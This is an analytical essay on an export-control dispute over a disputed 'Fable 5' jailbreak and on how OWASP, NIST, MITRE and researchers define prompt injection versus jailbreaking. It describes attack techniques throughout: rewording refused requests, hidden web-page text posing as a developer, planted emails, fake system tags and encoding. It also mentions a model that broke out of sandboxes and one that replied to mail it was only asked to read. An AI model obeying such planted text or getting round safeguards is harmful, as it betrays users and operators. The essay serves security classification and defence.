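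Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read the research report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she wrote, explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris argues that this "is not a guardrail bypass". She considers it the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and says no one could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government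 to lift the restrictions.

### Where Fable 5's rules were meant to lie

These accounts differ mostly over what the model was supposed to refuse, and much less over what it did. The government treated the episode as a serious jailbreak, Anthropic treated it as a minor one, and Moussouris did not consider it a jailbreak.

After the models returned, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block. The classifiers should always block work with little defensive value, such as building ransomware. They should also block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, including writing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Finding flaws that other tools can find is low-risk, and Anthropic would rather allow it, but the classifiers block much of it as a safety margin. Fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign.

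By this list, the refused request to review the code fell in the safety margin and the granted request to fix it was largely benign, which favours Moussouris. The exploit demonstration is harder to excuse, because Anthropic lists writing exploits as high-risk work. A script that tests a repair generally has to try to trigger the original flaw, which may be why Moussouris describes tests where Anthropic describes an exploit. Anthropic's summary of the whole affair as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" leaves out this overlap.

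The list is weak evidence of what the rules were on 9 June, since Anthropic wrote it after the dispute and had a lot of money at stake. The detailed public accounts of the Amazon report also come from Anthropic and from an expert it chose to consult. But the officials' claim about dangerous capabilities reached the press with less detail. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* suggests that their better argument was that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. A filter that fails on a simple rewording might well fail on something worse. That is a reason to test the filter further, but it doesn't show that the reported output was harmful.

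Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. A user who found another wording in July and got the same help would have been evading a safeguard built to prevent that. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by November, with Fable 5.2, the company was blocking 55% fewer requests in early tests. The same exchange can be ordinary use under one version of the rules and a jailbreak under the next, so a reader can't tell which it is from the transcript alone.

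### The label's legal weight

Lutnick did not need a legal definition of "jailbreak" because his letter used a procedure that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the procedure fits. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets back an answer, never the model's parameters or code, so calling this a release of the technology is a considerable stretch. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. Even so, a disputed "jailbreak" label could help trigger an order with criminal penalties before a court had tested the theory that access is an export.

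The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick gave the terms in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

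Anthropic also promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks, but pointed out that developers and governments had no agreed standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the one that security teams use for software flaws.

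## Users who override an application's rules, and how published standards classify them

Suppose an online shop runs a support bot on a general-purpose model. The shop's system prompt tells the bot to discuss only orders and returns, never to recommend a competitor, and to keep these instructions private. A customer types a message that gets the bot to break all three rules. The bot praises a competitor's prices and prints its system prompt.

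When a customer gets a chatbot to praise a shop against its operator's instructions, the attacker is the user, as in most jailbreaks, and nobody has planted text in a web page or an email. But the customer has broken only the application's rules. Makers don't train models to refuse to praise shops, and the same model would praise one without objection in a price-comparison app. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks operators above users, and here the model let a user overrule an operator. The attack is therefore a direct prompt injection, if injection means that a model gives text more authority than its source has. Many people would still say that the customer jailbroke the bot, and the wording of some published standards supports them.

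Praising a rival clearly contradicts an instruction, but revealing a system prompt may not. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, cites research in which a small, fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of prompts across all the models and datasets tested. One query asked the model to repeat everything in the conversation, without telling it to ignore any instruction. If the shop never asked for confidentiality, a bot that complies is following the only instruction it was given on the subject. Damianakis and Psounis include extracting a confidential system prompt among their examples of injection. The prompt's confidentiality matters because their definition requires the response to violate the system prompt's rules or the user's intent.

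### Jailbreaking as a kind of injection

The best-known advocate of this view is OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. Its documents have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks to language-model applications since 2023.

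In *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from its 2025 edition, OWASP defined prompt injection by its effect, as a prompt changing the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. It called jailbreaking a form of prompt injection in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August. Respan reports that OWASP now treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection, in which the attacker specifically wants the model to violate its safety protocols.

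This view suits OWASP's readers, who build applications. The usual counterexample is a jailbreak sent to a bare model, which has no operator instructions to override. That case rarely comes up in these developers' work, because an application always has a developer with intentions. The shop receives messages that extract bomb instructions and messages that extract praise for a rival through the same text box, and it wants neither result.

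Damianakis and Psounis put the maker's hard rules and safety training in the top tier of their ranking, above the operator's prompt and the user's message. If injection means that lower-ranked text overrides something ranked higher, then a user who gets past safety training has carried out an injection against the highest rank. Damianakis and Psounis avoid this conclusion by defining injections as violations below the top tier and jailbreaks as attacks on the top tier. Someone who agrees with OWASP could reasonably ask why attacks on the top tier should be classified differently.

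One answer is that the maker's rules are mostly behaviours the model learned in training, not text in its context. A user can get past them without the model misjudging whose instructions take priority. If a person hides a request in an unusual encoding, the model fails to recognise that it should refuse, but the person hasn't posed as the maker. This is injection only if the word covers any input with an unwelcome effect, which is roughly how OWASP defines it. Under that definition, a false claim on a CV would also count if it fooled a hiring tool, since the tool's builders didn't intend that.

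OWASP's own advice is also hard to reconcile with this classification. In the 2025 entry, OWASP says that developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and input handling, but that preventing jailbreaks effectively requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. If jailbreaking were simply one kind of injection, general advice about injection ought to cover it.

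*Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, a chart of more than 185 techniques from the security company CrowdStrike, includes bypassed safety controls among the results of prompt injection. This claim is similar to OWASP's but weaker, because it does not imply that every bypass is an injection.

### Jailbreaking as a separate attack

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning originally put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. Willison objected to this classification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short post with the same title as the taxonomy. Willison's test for prompt injection is whether an application has combined trusted and untrusted text. Asking a bare model for bomb instructions is not prompt injection by this test, because no application has combined the two. The support-bot attack is, because the shop's software added the customer's message to the shop's prompt.

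Keeping the names apart has a practical use, because people who merge them tend to judge both attacks by the more familiar one. A manager who thinks prompt injection means getting a chatbot to say something rude may see little reason to worry about an assistant that reads strangers' email. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that runs hacking exercises, advises testers to leave jailbreaks in the chat window until last, because they make "the best screenshots and the least valuable findings". That advice is sensible for a support bot but poor for models that can write software exploits, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a disputed jailbreak had shown two months earlier.

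Schulhoff moved to this position in December 2024, having previously thought that prompt injection meant tricking a model into doing something bad, and that jailbreaking was the special case of tricking a chatbot into violating a company's terms of service. The argument on social media began when Goodside posted an attack that used invisible text, and a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it was prompt injection. Willison explained how he distinguished the two, and Greshake drew a diagram. Schulhoff set out the old and new definitions side by side on Learn Prompting. Under the new ones, prompt injection overrides the developer's instructions in a prompt, while jailbreaking bypasses the model's safety mechanisms.

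The new definitions are clearer, but they don't separate the attacks as cleanly as Schulhoff suggests. Schulhoff describes jailbreaking as coercing a model "without any developer instructions". Taken literally, this means that nobody can jailbreak a product with a system prompt, yet Schulhoff's main example is a role-play prompt for ChatGPT, which has a system prompt. Elsewhere Schulhoff says only that jailbreaking doesn't necessarily override existing instructions, which is easier to defend but allows an attack to be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

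Schulhoff's example of injection seems to be one of these. A book-recommendation site asks users to describe themselves, and a user instead tells the model to threaten the president. If the model complies, its threat fits both terms, like the one from the recruitment startup's Twitter bot.

IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls prompt injection and jailbreaking "two distinct techniques", but adds that an attacker can use an injection to jailbreak a model, or use jailbreaking tactics to help an injection succeed. The two techniques can appear in the same message and still be distinct.

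### Overlapping categories

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that the two categories overlap but neither contains the other. They define a jailbreak by its goal and target, but an injection by how it works, so there is no reason to expect one to include the other. For example, a user who gets a translation tool to write code has carried out only an injection, while the grandmother role-play, sent to a bare model, is only a jailbreak.

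A jailbreak doesn't also count as a prompt injection just because the application has a system prompt. Suppose the operator's prompt says only that the model should be friendly and concise. A user could get bomb-making instructions from the model in a friendly, concise form without overriding that prompt. If the prompt also said never to discuss weapons, the same message would be an injection as well. The size of the overlap between the two categories therefore depends partly on how many of the model maker's rules operators repeat in their own prompts.

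Of the three views, this one fits the examples best. But it is awkward for anyone who must file each incident under one heading, because some attacks belong under two.

OWASP, Willison, and Damianakis and Psounis would all classify the support-bot attack as a direct injection and not a jailbreak, because it breaks no safety rule. They disagree about how to classify jailbreaks. The support-bot attack is contentious only when a standard defines jailbreaking more broadly than they do.

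### The wording of the standards

In March 2025, NIST revised its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), and rewrote the main definitions. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, which has separate entries for *LLM Prompt Injection* and *LLM Jailbreak*. OWASP added a second list, for agents, in December 2025. Its first risk is "agent goal hijack", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises. The last column of this table applies each wording to the shop's customer.

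| Document | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | Relation | The support-bot attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 edition | A prompt changes the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways | An injection that makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely | Jailbreaking is a kind of injection | Injection; a leaked system prompt also has its own entry |
| OWASP, 2026 edition, according to Respan | Input alters the model's behaviour in ways the application developer did not intend | A direct injection meant to make the model violate its safety protocols | Jailbreaking is a kind of direct injection | Direct injection; a leaked prompt comes under "hidden context exposure" |
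| OWASP, list for agents, according to Aikido | Part of "goal hijack", in which malicious text alters an agent's objectives or decisions | Not part of the definition | Not stated | Goal hijack, if the bot is an agent |
| NIST, 2023 edition | Direct form: a user injects text "intended to alter the behavior" of the model | A direct injection "for the purpose of model abuse" | Jailbreaking is a kind of direct injection | Direct injection, including extraction of the prompt |
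| NIST, 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues | An attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a more trusted party's prompt | A "direct prompting attack" meant to "circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs" | Direct injection and jailbreaking share a parent category and can coincide | Direct injection; arguably a jailbreak too |
| MITRE, ATLAS | Malicious prompts cause the model to act in unintended ways | Getting a model past its safety behaviours or guardrails to obtain outputs it should withhold | Separate entries that can apply to one attack | Direct injection; arguably a jailbreak too |

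Second-hand accounts of NIST's position are unreliable. Adversa AI's comparison of the two editions lists indirect prompt injection among the threats newly addressed in 2025, but the 2023 edition already had a full section on it. The bigger change was in how NIST treated direct attacks.

The 2023 edition's glossary had two entries for injection. "Prompt injection" covered prompts designed to let a user perform unintended or unauthorised actions, while the plural, "prompt injections", covered instructions that make a system write about a topic its designers prohibited, which is close to an ordinary definition of jailbreaking.

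Vassilev and colleagues introduced a wider category, the direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user. It includes direct prompt injection, in which the user's instructions are added to more trusted ones such as a system prompt, a definition very close to Willison's test. It also includes jailbreaking. They don't explain how the two relate, but they mention an attacker who could "inject a jailbreak" that overrides the system prompt, so they evidently accept that one attack can be both.

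The two editions describe nearly the same techniques, including making the model begin its reply with agreement, telling it not to refuse, restricting its style, and giving it a role to play. NIST classified these as techniques for direct prompt injection in 2023 and as techniques for direct prompting attacks in 2025.

The section on direct prompting attacks has the identifier NISTAML.018, but the index still lists that number under the old name, "Prompt Injection". A security team that tags incidents by number would therefore file a jailbreak of a bare model as prompt injection, contrary to the 2025 definition. This may be one reason people report NIST's position differently.

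The 2025 edition is less clear about whether the shop's customer is a jailbreaker. In the passage that defines jailbreaking, Vassilev and colleagues refer to defences that a "developer or deployer" has created against "harmful or undesirable output". Elsewhere they count system prompts among the technical restrictions that an attacker might circumvent. The shop is a deployer, praise for a rival is undesirable to it, and its rule is in a system prompt, so on this reading the customer's message is both a jailbreak and a direct injection. But the defining passage also calls the defences "model-level", and its example of a jailbreak circumvents refusals, which suggests a narrower meaning. Revealing the system prompt is easier to classify, because NIST lists prompt extraction separately as a breach of privacy.

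MITRE's definition is also ambiguous. It defines a jailbreak as getting past a model's safety behaviours "and/or guardrails" to obtain what the model "is intended to withhold", but doesn't specify whose intention counts. If the operator's intention counts, the support-bot attack is a jailbreak. MITRE also mentions discovering information about the system as a use for jailbreaks.

The two ATLAS entries also overlap. MITRE's jailbreaking strategies include instruction override, the use of phrases that tell the model to disregard earlier constraints, which was the original form of prompt injection. MITRE's *Direct* entry, which covers injections typed by the user, lists generating harmful content as an example of their purpose.

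This overlap is less of a problem in ATLAS than it would be in a list of mutually exclusive categories. ATLAS records steps that an attacker can combine, so an analyst can attach both labels to one incident. According to MITRE, injection can give an attacker a first foothold in a system, and jailbreaking can help the attacker evade defences or gain privileges.

MITRE also counts a model as jailbroken if someone has changed its weights or removed its guardrails, which includes uncensored open models that refuse nothing. Under this definition, jailbreaking can't be a kind of prompt injection, because someone can retrain a model without injecting a prompt. MITRE appears to have revised the entry fairly recently, since the copy on the third-party site PromptRiskDB cites a paper from January 2026.

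### OWASP's attention to consequences

OWASP has increasingly sorted risks by their consequences. In 2026 it renamed its entry on system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure" and extended it to tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the context that the user isn't meant to see. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP rates such leaks from informational to critical, depending on what they let an attacker do next. It tells developers to assume that attackers can discover hidden context. On this advice, the shop shouldn't put anything in its bot's prompt that would do much harm if the bot printed it.

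OWASP's list for agents depends even less on what an attack is called. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI01 Explained* reports that an attacker can hijack an agent's goal through a user's message or any other content the agent reads. If the shop's bot could issue refunds, a customer who talked it into an undeserved one would have hijacked its goal, whether or not anyone called this a jailbreak. OWASP's older list covers models that serve as components of an application, and the newer one covers models that act through tools. A support bot that answers questions and issues refunds could reasonably fall under both, and OWASP recommends reading the two lists together.

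Classifying attacks by their consequences makes them harder to count. For the 2026 edition, OWASP sorted 6,639 incidents from public records. By raw count, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten, but it stayed first because practitioners' votes carried three quarters of the weight. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working so hard to stop injections that fewer clean examples reach the databases. The sorting method might also have lowered the count. An injection that leaks customer records is also sensitive information disclosure, which has its own entry, and someone who had to pick one label might well choose the one that describes the result rather than the method of attack.

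In its September announcement, OWASP promoted the new edition's expanded mappings to other frameworks. Invicti names nine of these frameworks, including ATLAS and two NIST documents, but not the NIST taxonomy that defines prompt injection and jailbreaking. A mapping would not remove the disagreement, because OWASP can link its injection entry to MITRE's even though OWASP includes jailbreaking in injection and MITRE gives it a separate entry.

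### Datasets without common labels

Researchers who publish attack datasets haven't agreed on labels either. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public prompt-injection datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026 and found that none used a standard set of attack categories. Some only mark each text as an attack or not, while others describe the technique in free text. Many are organised by how the text reached the model, what the attacker wanted, or how someone generated the attack. Damianakis and Psounis also point out that NIST, MITRE and OWASP share little beyond the division into direct and indirect attacks. The standards therefore could not easily have supplied a common scheme.

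This makes test results hard to compare. A filter that catches 90% of jailbreaks and 50% of instructions hidden in documents would catch 82% of the attacks in a dataset made up of four-fifths jailbreaks and one-fifth hidden instructions. With those proportions reversed, it would catch 58%. If both datasets were called "prompt injection" and labeled each text only as an attack or harmless, a reader couldn't tell why the same filter got such different scores. If two filters were tested on different datasets, the weaker one could easily get the higher score.

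The shop wants to know how often customers can talk its bot out of the shop's own rules. A published attack success rate for "direct prompt injection" might come mostly from attempts to get forbidden content, which the maker also trains the model to refuse. That training doesn't cover the shop's rule about competitors, so the published rate could make the bot look safer than it is.

Relabelling the data helps with some of this. Damianakis and Psounis labelled thousands of entries in their own collection by how the attacker had constructed the text, for example by faking its source or disguising it from inspection. They found that widely used benchmarks for agents test only some of these methods, and that attackers in LLMail-Inject, a public competition whose entrants could adapt to the defences, favoured methods that the benchmarks underrepresent.

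Damianakis and Psounis deliberately left the attacker's goal out of their classification. Their labels distinguish a faked system message from a role play, but not an attack on an operator's rule from an attack on a maker's rule. Anyone who wanted to count those separately would have to use each dataset's original labels, which their collection preserves, or read the attacks.

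## Entry point and exploited weakness as two separate questions

Attempts to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking often conflate the entry point, the channel through which hostile text reaches the model, with the exploited weakness, which is either misplaced trust in a source or a gap in the safety rules. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described prompt injection by its entry point, writing in a post that Willison quotes that attackers "hide malicious instructions in websites, emails, or other sources". Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack* also describes jailbreaks by their entry point, as attacks that require direct input to the model.

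Researchers also mix the two questions. Hofer and colleagues define injection by the weakness it exploits, the joining of trusted and untrusted content, but they define jailbreaking by the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues separate the two attacks by objective, but in their timeline of attacks they identify indirect injection by where the text comes from and jailbreaking by how the attacker writes it.

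All these accounts agree on how to classify the two most familiar attacks, in which a user persuades a chatbot to give bomb instructions or a stranger hijacks an assistant with an email. They disagree when hostile text enters by one route and exploits the weakness that people associate with the other route.

### Four attacks on one email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant built on a general-purpose model. The company's system prompt forbids sending attachments to outside addresses. The model's maker has trained it to refuse help with chemical weapons.

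| Entry point | Misplaced trust in a source | Gap in the safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | An employee types a fake notice from the IT department lifting the ban on outside attachments, and the assistant sends one | An employee asks in an unusual encoding how to make a nerve agent, and the assistant explains |
| Untrusted data | A stranger's email orders the assistant to forward the user's mail, and it does | An employee tells the assistant to answer customers' questions. One customer's email contains the encoded request, and the assistant explains |

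The fake notice is a direct injection, though under the wording of some standards it would also be a jailbreak. People who define injection by its entry point would not count it as an injection, because it arrives in the conversation.

The customer's email is the least familiar case. The employee had asked the assistant to answer such emails, so the assistant gave this one no more authority than the employee had granted. It failed because it didn't recognise a request that its maker had trained it to refuse, and it would have made the same mistake if the employee had typed the request. The attack therefore has the same entry point as the stranger's hijack but exploits the same weakness as the employee's jailbreak.

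If the employee had asked only for a summary of the email, and the assistant had explained how to make the nerve agent anyway, it would have made both mistakes. A single attack may therefore need both weaknesses.

### The web page that revived "Sydney"

In 2023, a web page carried something close to a jailbreak. At the end of April, the entrepreneur Cristiano Giardina launched a website called Bring Sydney Back, with a 160-word prompt in a corner where a human reader would hardly notice it. Sydney was an erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Microsoft shut the persona down after some embarrassing behaviour. According to Popular Science, Sydney seems to have been a development prototype with looser guardrails.

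Bing Chat could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser from a sidebar if the user allowed it. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen*, hidden text on Giardina's site told the chatbot that it was talking to a Microsoft developer with ultimate control over it. The chatbot then answered as Sydney, told Giardina that it wanted to be human, and proposed marriage. The site had more than 1,000 visitors in its first 24 hours. The trick stopped working in mid-May, but Giardina got it working again by pasting a prompt into a Word document stored on Microsoft's cloud service.

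TechRadar calls this indirect prompt injection and contrasts it with a jailbreak, in which someone types the prompt. This correctly describes the entry point. But the text was meant to free the chatbot from its maker's limits, and many visitors presumably opened the page to meet Sydney. They had the same purpose as a jailbreaker, even though they typed none of the hostile text.

The attack also relied on misplaced trust, since text on a web page has no authority to establish who is a Microsoft developer. The reported outputs were strange but not dangerous. A marriage proposal breaks Microsoft's rules for Bing more clearly than it breaks any safety rule of the underlying model. The case is good evidence that data can contain the kind of text jailbreakers use, but weaker evidence that such text could make a model produce seriously harmful content.

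Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* quotes researchers who used the same sidebar in another demonstration, planting text in a website that the user was visiting. The text silently turned the chatbot into a con artist that sought out the user's personal information and passed it on. The entry point was the same as in Giardina's demonstration, but the victim was the user, and the attack depended on the chatbot's trust in the page.

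A new persona does not always mean a jailbreak either. Johann Rehberger put instructions in the transcript of a YouTube video, and when asked to summarise it, ChatGPT introduced itself as a hacker named Genie and told a joke about atoms. ChatGPT followed text that had no authority, but telling the joke broke no safety rule, so this was prompt injection without a jailbreak.

### Delivery, goal, construction and search method

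Attacks also vary in ways that the table's two questions don't cover. *PIAtlas*, the taxonomy at the centre of Damianakis and Psounis's (2026) survey, separates four features. Delivery is how the text reaches the model, including the entry point, the exact channel, the medium, any hiding of the text from people, and whether the attacker spreads it over several turns. The goal is the kind of thing the attacker asks for, such as stolen data or harmful content. Construction is how the attacker builds the text around that request. The search method is how the attacker found the text, whether by hand or with a program that tries many versions.

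Only construction determines an attack's place in the taxonomy. In its running example, an attacker wants an email assistant to send the meeting notes to an outside address. With that request fixed, the attacker can change six parts of the text:

- **The instruction itself:** cancel earlier orders, or present the request as a step in the user's task.
- **The apparent source:** put the request inside a fake system tag.
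- **Legibility:** encode the request so that filters miss it.
- **The reason to comply:** claim to be the user's boss.
- **The situation:** tell the model that it is in a simulation.
- **The form of the response:** forbid it to ask for confirmation.

None of these constructions is exclusive to injection or jailbreaking. Personas, bans on refusing and strings of meaningless characters all originated in jailbreak research, and Damianakis and Psounis found them in injections too. Of the 4,663 benchmark templates they labelled, 75 combined a changed situation with a constraint on the response, which is typical of jailbreaks. Yet 61 of those 75 came from injection benchmarks. The entry point doesn't determine the construction either. Disguised text appeared in only 5% of the benchmark templates, but in 69% of a sample from the LLMail-Inject competition, where every attack arrived by email.

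The exploited weakness is separate from the four features, and an observer often can't infer it from any one of them. A persona that gets an assistant to send the meeting notes exploits misplaced trust, but the same persona might exploit a gap in the assistant's safety training to get ransomware. But a harmful goal doesn't establish which weakness an attack exploits. Damianakis and Psounis, when sorting their datasets, kept harmful requests that someone had planted in documents because these overrode the user's task. They classed 20 of the 24 templates from another benchmark as jailbreaks because these targeted safety training.

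Earlier classifications rarely separate these features. Damianakis and Psounis collected 1,488 categories from 44 schemes, and 709 of them described something other than construction.

### When an instruction in data is legitimate

We can call trust misplaced only if we know how much trust was appropriate. A user who says "follow the recipe from this website" wants the assistant to follow a stranger's instructions, at least about cooking. Siu, He and colleagues (March 2026) use this example in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* to argue that an instruction in data is not enough to make an injection. The assistant should follow the recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, but not an instruction on the same unvetted page to email all the user's data somewhere.

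Siu and colleagues present this as a fault in the 2023 definition of prompt injection by Liu and colleagues, under which both sentences might count merely because they come from outside. The criticism is not quite fair. When they write the older definition in their own notation, it also requires an action that doesn't serve the user's objective, and baking at the stated temperature does serve it. Their complaint applies better to detectors that flag every instruction in a document. (Neil Gong is an author of both the 2023 definition and the new framework.)

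An email's authority can depend entirely on what the user said. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, and only one of them claimed that a policy or an earlier agreement authorised the assistant to reply. The user either asked the assistant to reply or gave it a task that only involved reading, such as a summary. Whichever version arrived, replying was right only if the user had asked for it.

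Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, replied over 97% of the time when the user had asked it to. When the user had asked it only to read the emails, it still replied to 54.0% of those that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. The false claims therefore made little difference, and the main failure was that the model did more than the user had asked. A version trained to resist injection did worse, replying to 88.2% of the emails with false claims and 85.1% of the others.

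Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested two detectors on the emails without the user's request, and these distinguished the two versions about as well as chance. This counts less against the detectors than it may seem to, because neither version was an attack in itself and both called for the same response.

### A formal account of authority

Siu and colleagues try to state exactly when an agent's action is secure. They start from the idea that no action is secure or insecure in itself, because that depends on who asked for it and why. They call everything relevant to this decision the execution context. Leaving out the subscripts that mark each time step, it is

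C = (p, T, M, E, S, G).

Here p is the user's prompt, and T is the trajectory, the agent's actions so far and the result of each. M is the agent's memory, which includes the system prompt. E is the state of outside systems, such as a shopping cart. S is the set of authenticated sources, such as a logged-in user. G is a graph of permissions that records which sources may access or influence which others. In the running example of a cooking assistant, S includes the user and the pantry database but not recipe blogs.

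They then imagine five "oracle functions" that always return the right answer. Nobody can build perfect versions, but as with similar devices in cryptography, their purpose is to specify what information a defence would need.

- Hₚ(p) gives the user's objective, o.
- Hₜ(T, o) is 1 if the trajectory serves that objective, and 0 if it doesn't.
- Hₐ(a, T, o) is 1 if the next action, a, serves the objective, and 0 if it doesn't.
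- I identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for the action.
- L traces each input to its sources.

The framework also needs O, the set of all objectives an agent is allowed to pursue. In safety training, the developer tries to teach the model which objectives fall outside this set.

Siu and colleagues define four properties. *Task alignment* requires a permitted objective and a trajectory that serves it. A cooking assistant violates it by drifting from ordering ingredients to buying a skillet. *Action alignment* requires each action to serve the objective, which rules out recording the user's conversations to suggest recipes. *Source authorization* concerns whose instructions the agent follows. *Data isolation* requires information to stay within its permitted boundaries, so the assistant must not tell one user another user's grocery budget.

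An action is secure if and only if all of these hold:

- **Task alignment:** o ∈ O and Hₜ(T, o) = 1.
- **Action alignment:** Hₐ(a, T, o) = 1.
- **Source authorization:** for every source s of every instruction that led to the action, s ∈ S or Hₐ(a, T, o) = 1.
- **Data isolation:** G permits every flow of information from its source to its destination.

The "or" allows the recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, which serves the user's objective even though the website is not in S.

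In this framework, an *indirect prompt injection* occurs when at least one source of the instructions is outside S and Hₐ(a, T, o) = 0. An email that gets a summarising agent to send customer data to a stranger meets both conditions. A *direct prompt injection* occurs when an authenticated user's request conflicts with the system's objective, written Hₜ(T, o_system) = 0. For example, a customer might tell a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain a confidential pricing algorithm. A *jailbreak* occurs when o ∉ O, as when a researcher asks for instructions for weaponising anthrax. No user is allowed those instructions, whereas an auditor might legitimately ask about the pricing algorithm.

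These definitions separate direct injection from jailbreaking by the kind of rule the attack targets, as the table of email attacks does. But they still combine the questions of entry point and exploited weakness, because they count an attack as a jailbreak only if the forbidden objective comes from the user.

### A condition that never decides a case

The formula for a secure action has a logical flaw. It requires that the action serve the user's objective, and also that either all the sources of its instructions are authenticated or the action serves the user's objective. Any action that meets the first requirement automatically meets the second, so deleting the second would never change whether an action counts as secure.

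Siu and colleagues give an example that is supposed to show the opposite. A user tells the cooking assistant to order ingredients for dinner. The recipe page contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876", and the assistant pays with that card. They say the trajectory and the purchase still serve the user's objective, but using that card violates security because only the user may choose a card.

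That verdict seems right, but their formula gives the opposite one. By their own account, task alignment and action alignment both hold. The source condition is also met, because it requires only that the source be authenticated or that the action serve the objective, and the action does serve it. Data isolation probably doesn't help, because the ingredient list also passes from the website to the shop. A graph that permits the order would therefore permit the choice of card too, unless it treats parts of the same page as different sources. The payment also doesn't meet their definition of an indirect injection, which requires an action that fails to serve the objective.

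The source of an instruction still matters for naming attacks. An assistant that records the user's conversations is insecure by the formula whether a web page told it to or it acted unprompted. The first case is an indirect injection, and Siu and colleagues call the second capability misuse.

The formula also misses some direct injections, because the definition of direct injection refers to the system's objective, but the formula tests only the user's. Suppose a customer persuades a shop's bot to praise a rival, which the shop's rules forbid. The formula counts the reply as secure because the customer is authenticated, the maker permits such praise, and the reply is what the customer asked for.

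### Forbidden requests from someone else

The definition of a jailbreak has a different problem, which appears in the table's data-borne attacks. If the employee asks the assistant to summarize an email, and the email gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent, the employee's objective is still harmless. The attack therefore counts as an indirect injection and not a jailbreak, even though the model's safety training also failed.

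The result is worse when the employee has told the assistant to answer customers' questions, because explaining the nerve agent arguably serves that objective. The attack is then neither an injection nor a jailbreak, and if the graph permits replies to customers, the explanation is secure under the formula. One could argue that the employee never meant to include such questions, which would make Hₐ zero. The attack would then be an injection, but still not a jailbreak.

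Looking only at the user's objective also makes the definition too broad. Someone who bluntly asks for anthrax instructions has an objective outside O. Since the formula requires a permitted objective for every secure action, even the agent's refusal would count as insecure.

### Possible repairs

In July most of the same researchers published a revised version without the formula. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, define indirect injection as a violation of source authorization alone. An agent violates source authorization whenever it acts on a command from a source that the deployer hasn't authorised, and the definition no longer contains an "or". The card instruction now correctly counts as a violation. The July version also treats a request that conflicts with higher-priority rules as a violation of task alignment, which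 covers the customer who gets a shop's bot to praise a rival.

But the revision has no exception for content the user has asked the agent to follow, such as a recipe. Read literally, it classifies "bake at 350°F" as an injection. It also still defines jailbreaking by what an authenticated user requests.

The revised test for actions is inconsistent too. Siu and colleagues now judge an action by whether it serves the agent's current objective, even if nobody authorised that objective. In one of their examples, a help-desk agent is investigating why Bob can't log in. It reads a forged log entry that lists Bob as an administrator, changes its plan, and gives him administrator access. They say that giving him access fails the test because it doesn't serve the investigation. But it should pass, because it serves the changed plan.

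The July paper's main evidence is that one of its authors went through all 45 attack tasks in two agent benchmarks and thought of an innocent setting for each. For instance, forwarding a Facebook security code to someone else is theft if a planted email orders it, but a user might want to send the code to a spouse. This is good support for the claim that an action's content alone can't identify an attack, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks mislabel anything, because they also specify where each instruction came from.

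A better repair would replace the "or" with a condition about delegation. An instruction from an unauthenticated source would be acceptable only if someone with authority had left that decision to the source. A user who says "Follow this recipe" lets the website decide the ingredients and the oven temperature, but not which payment card to use. The check would have to cover each decision within an action, because a single order involves both the ingredients and the card. OpenAI's rule that lets a coding assistant follow a project's instruction files has a similar logic.

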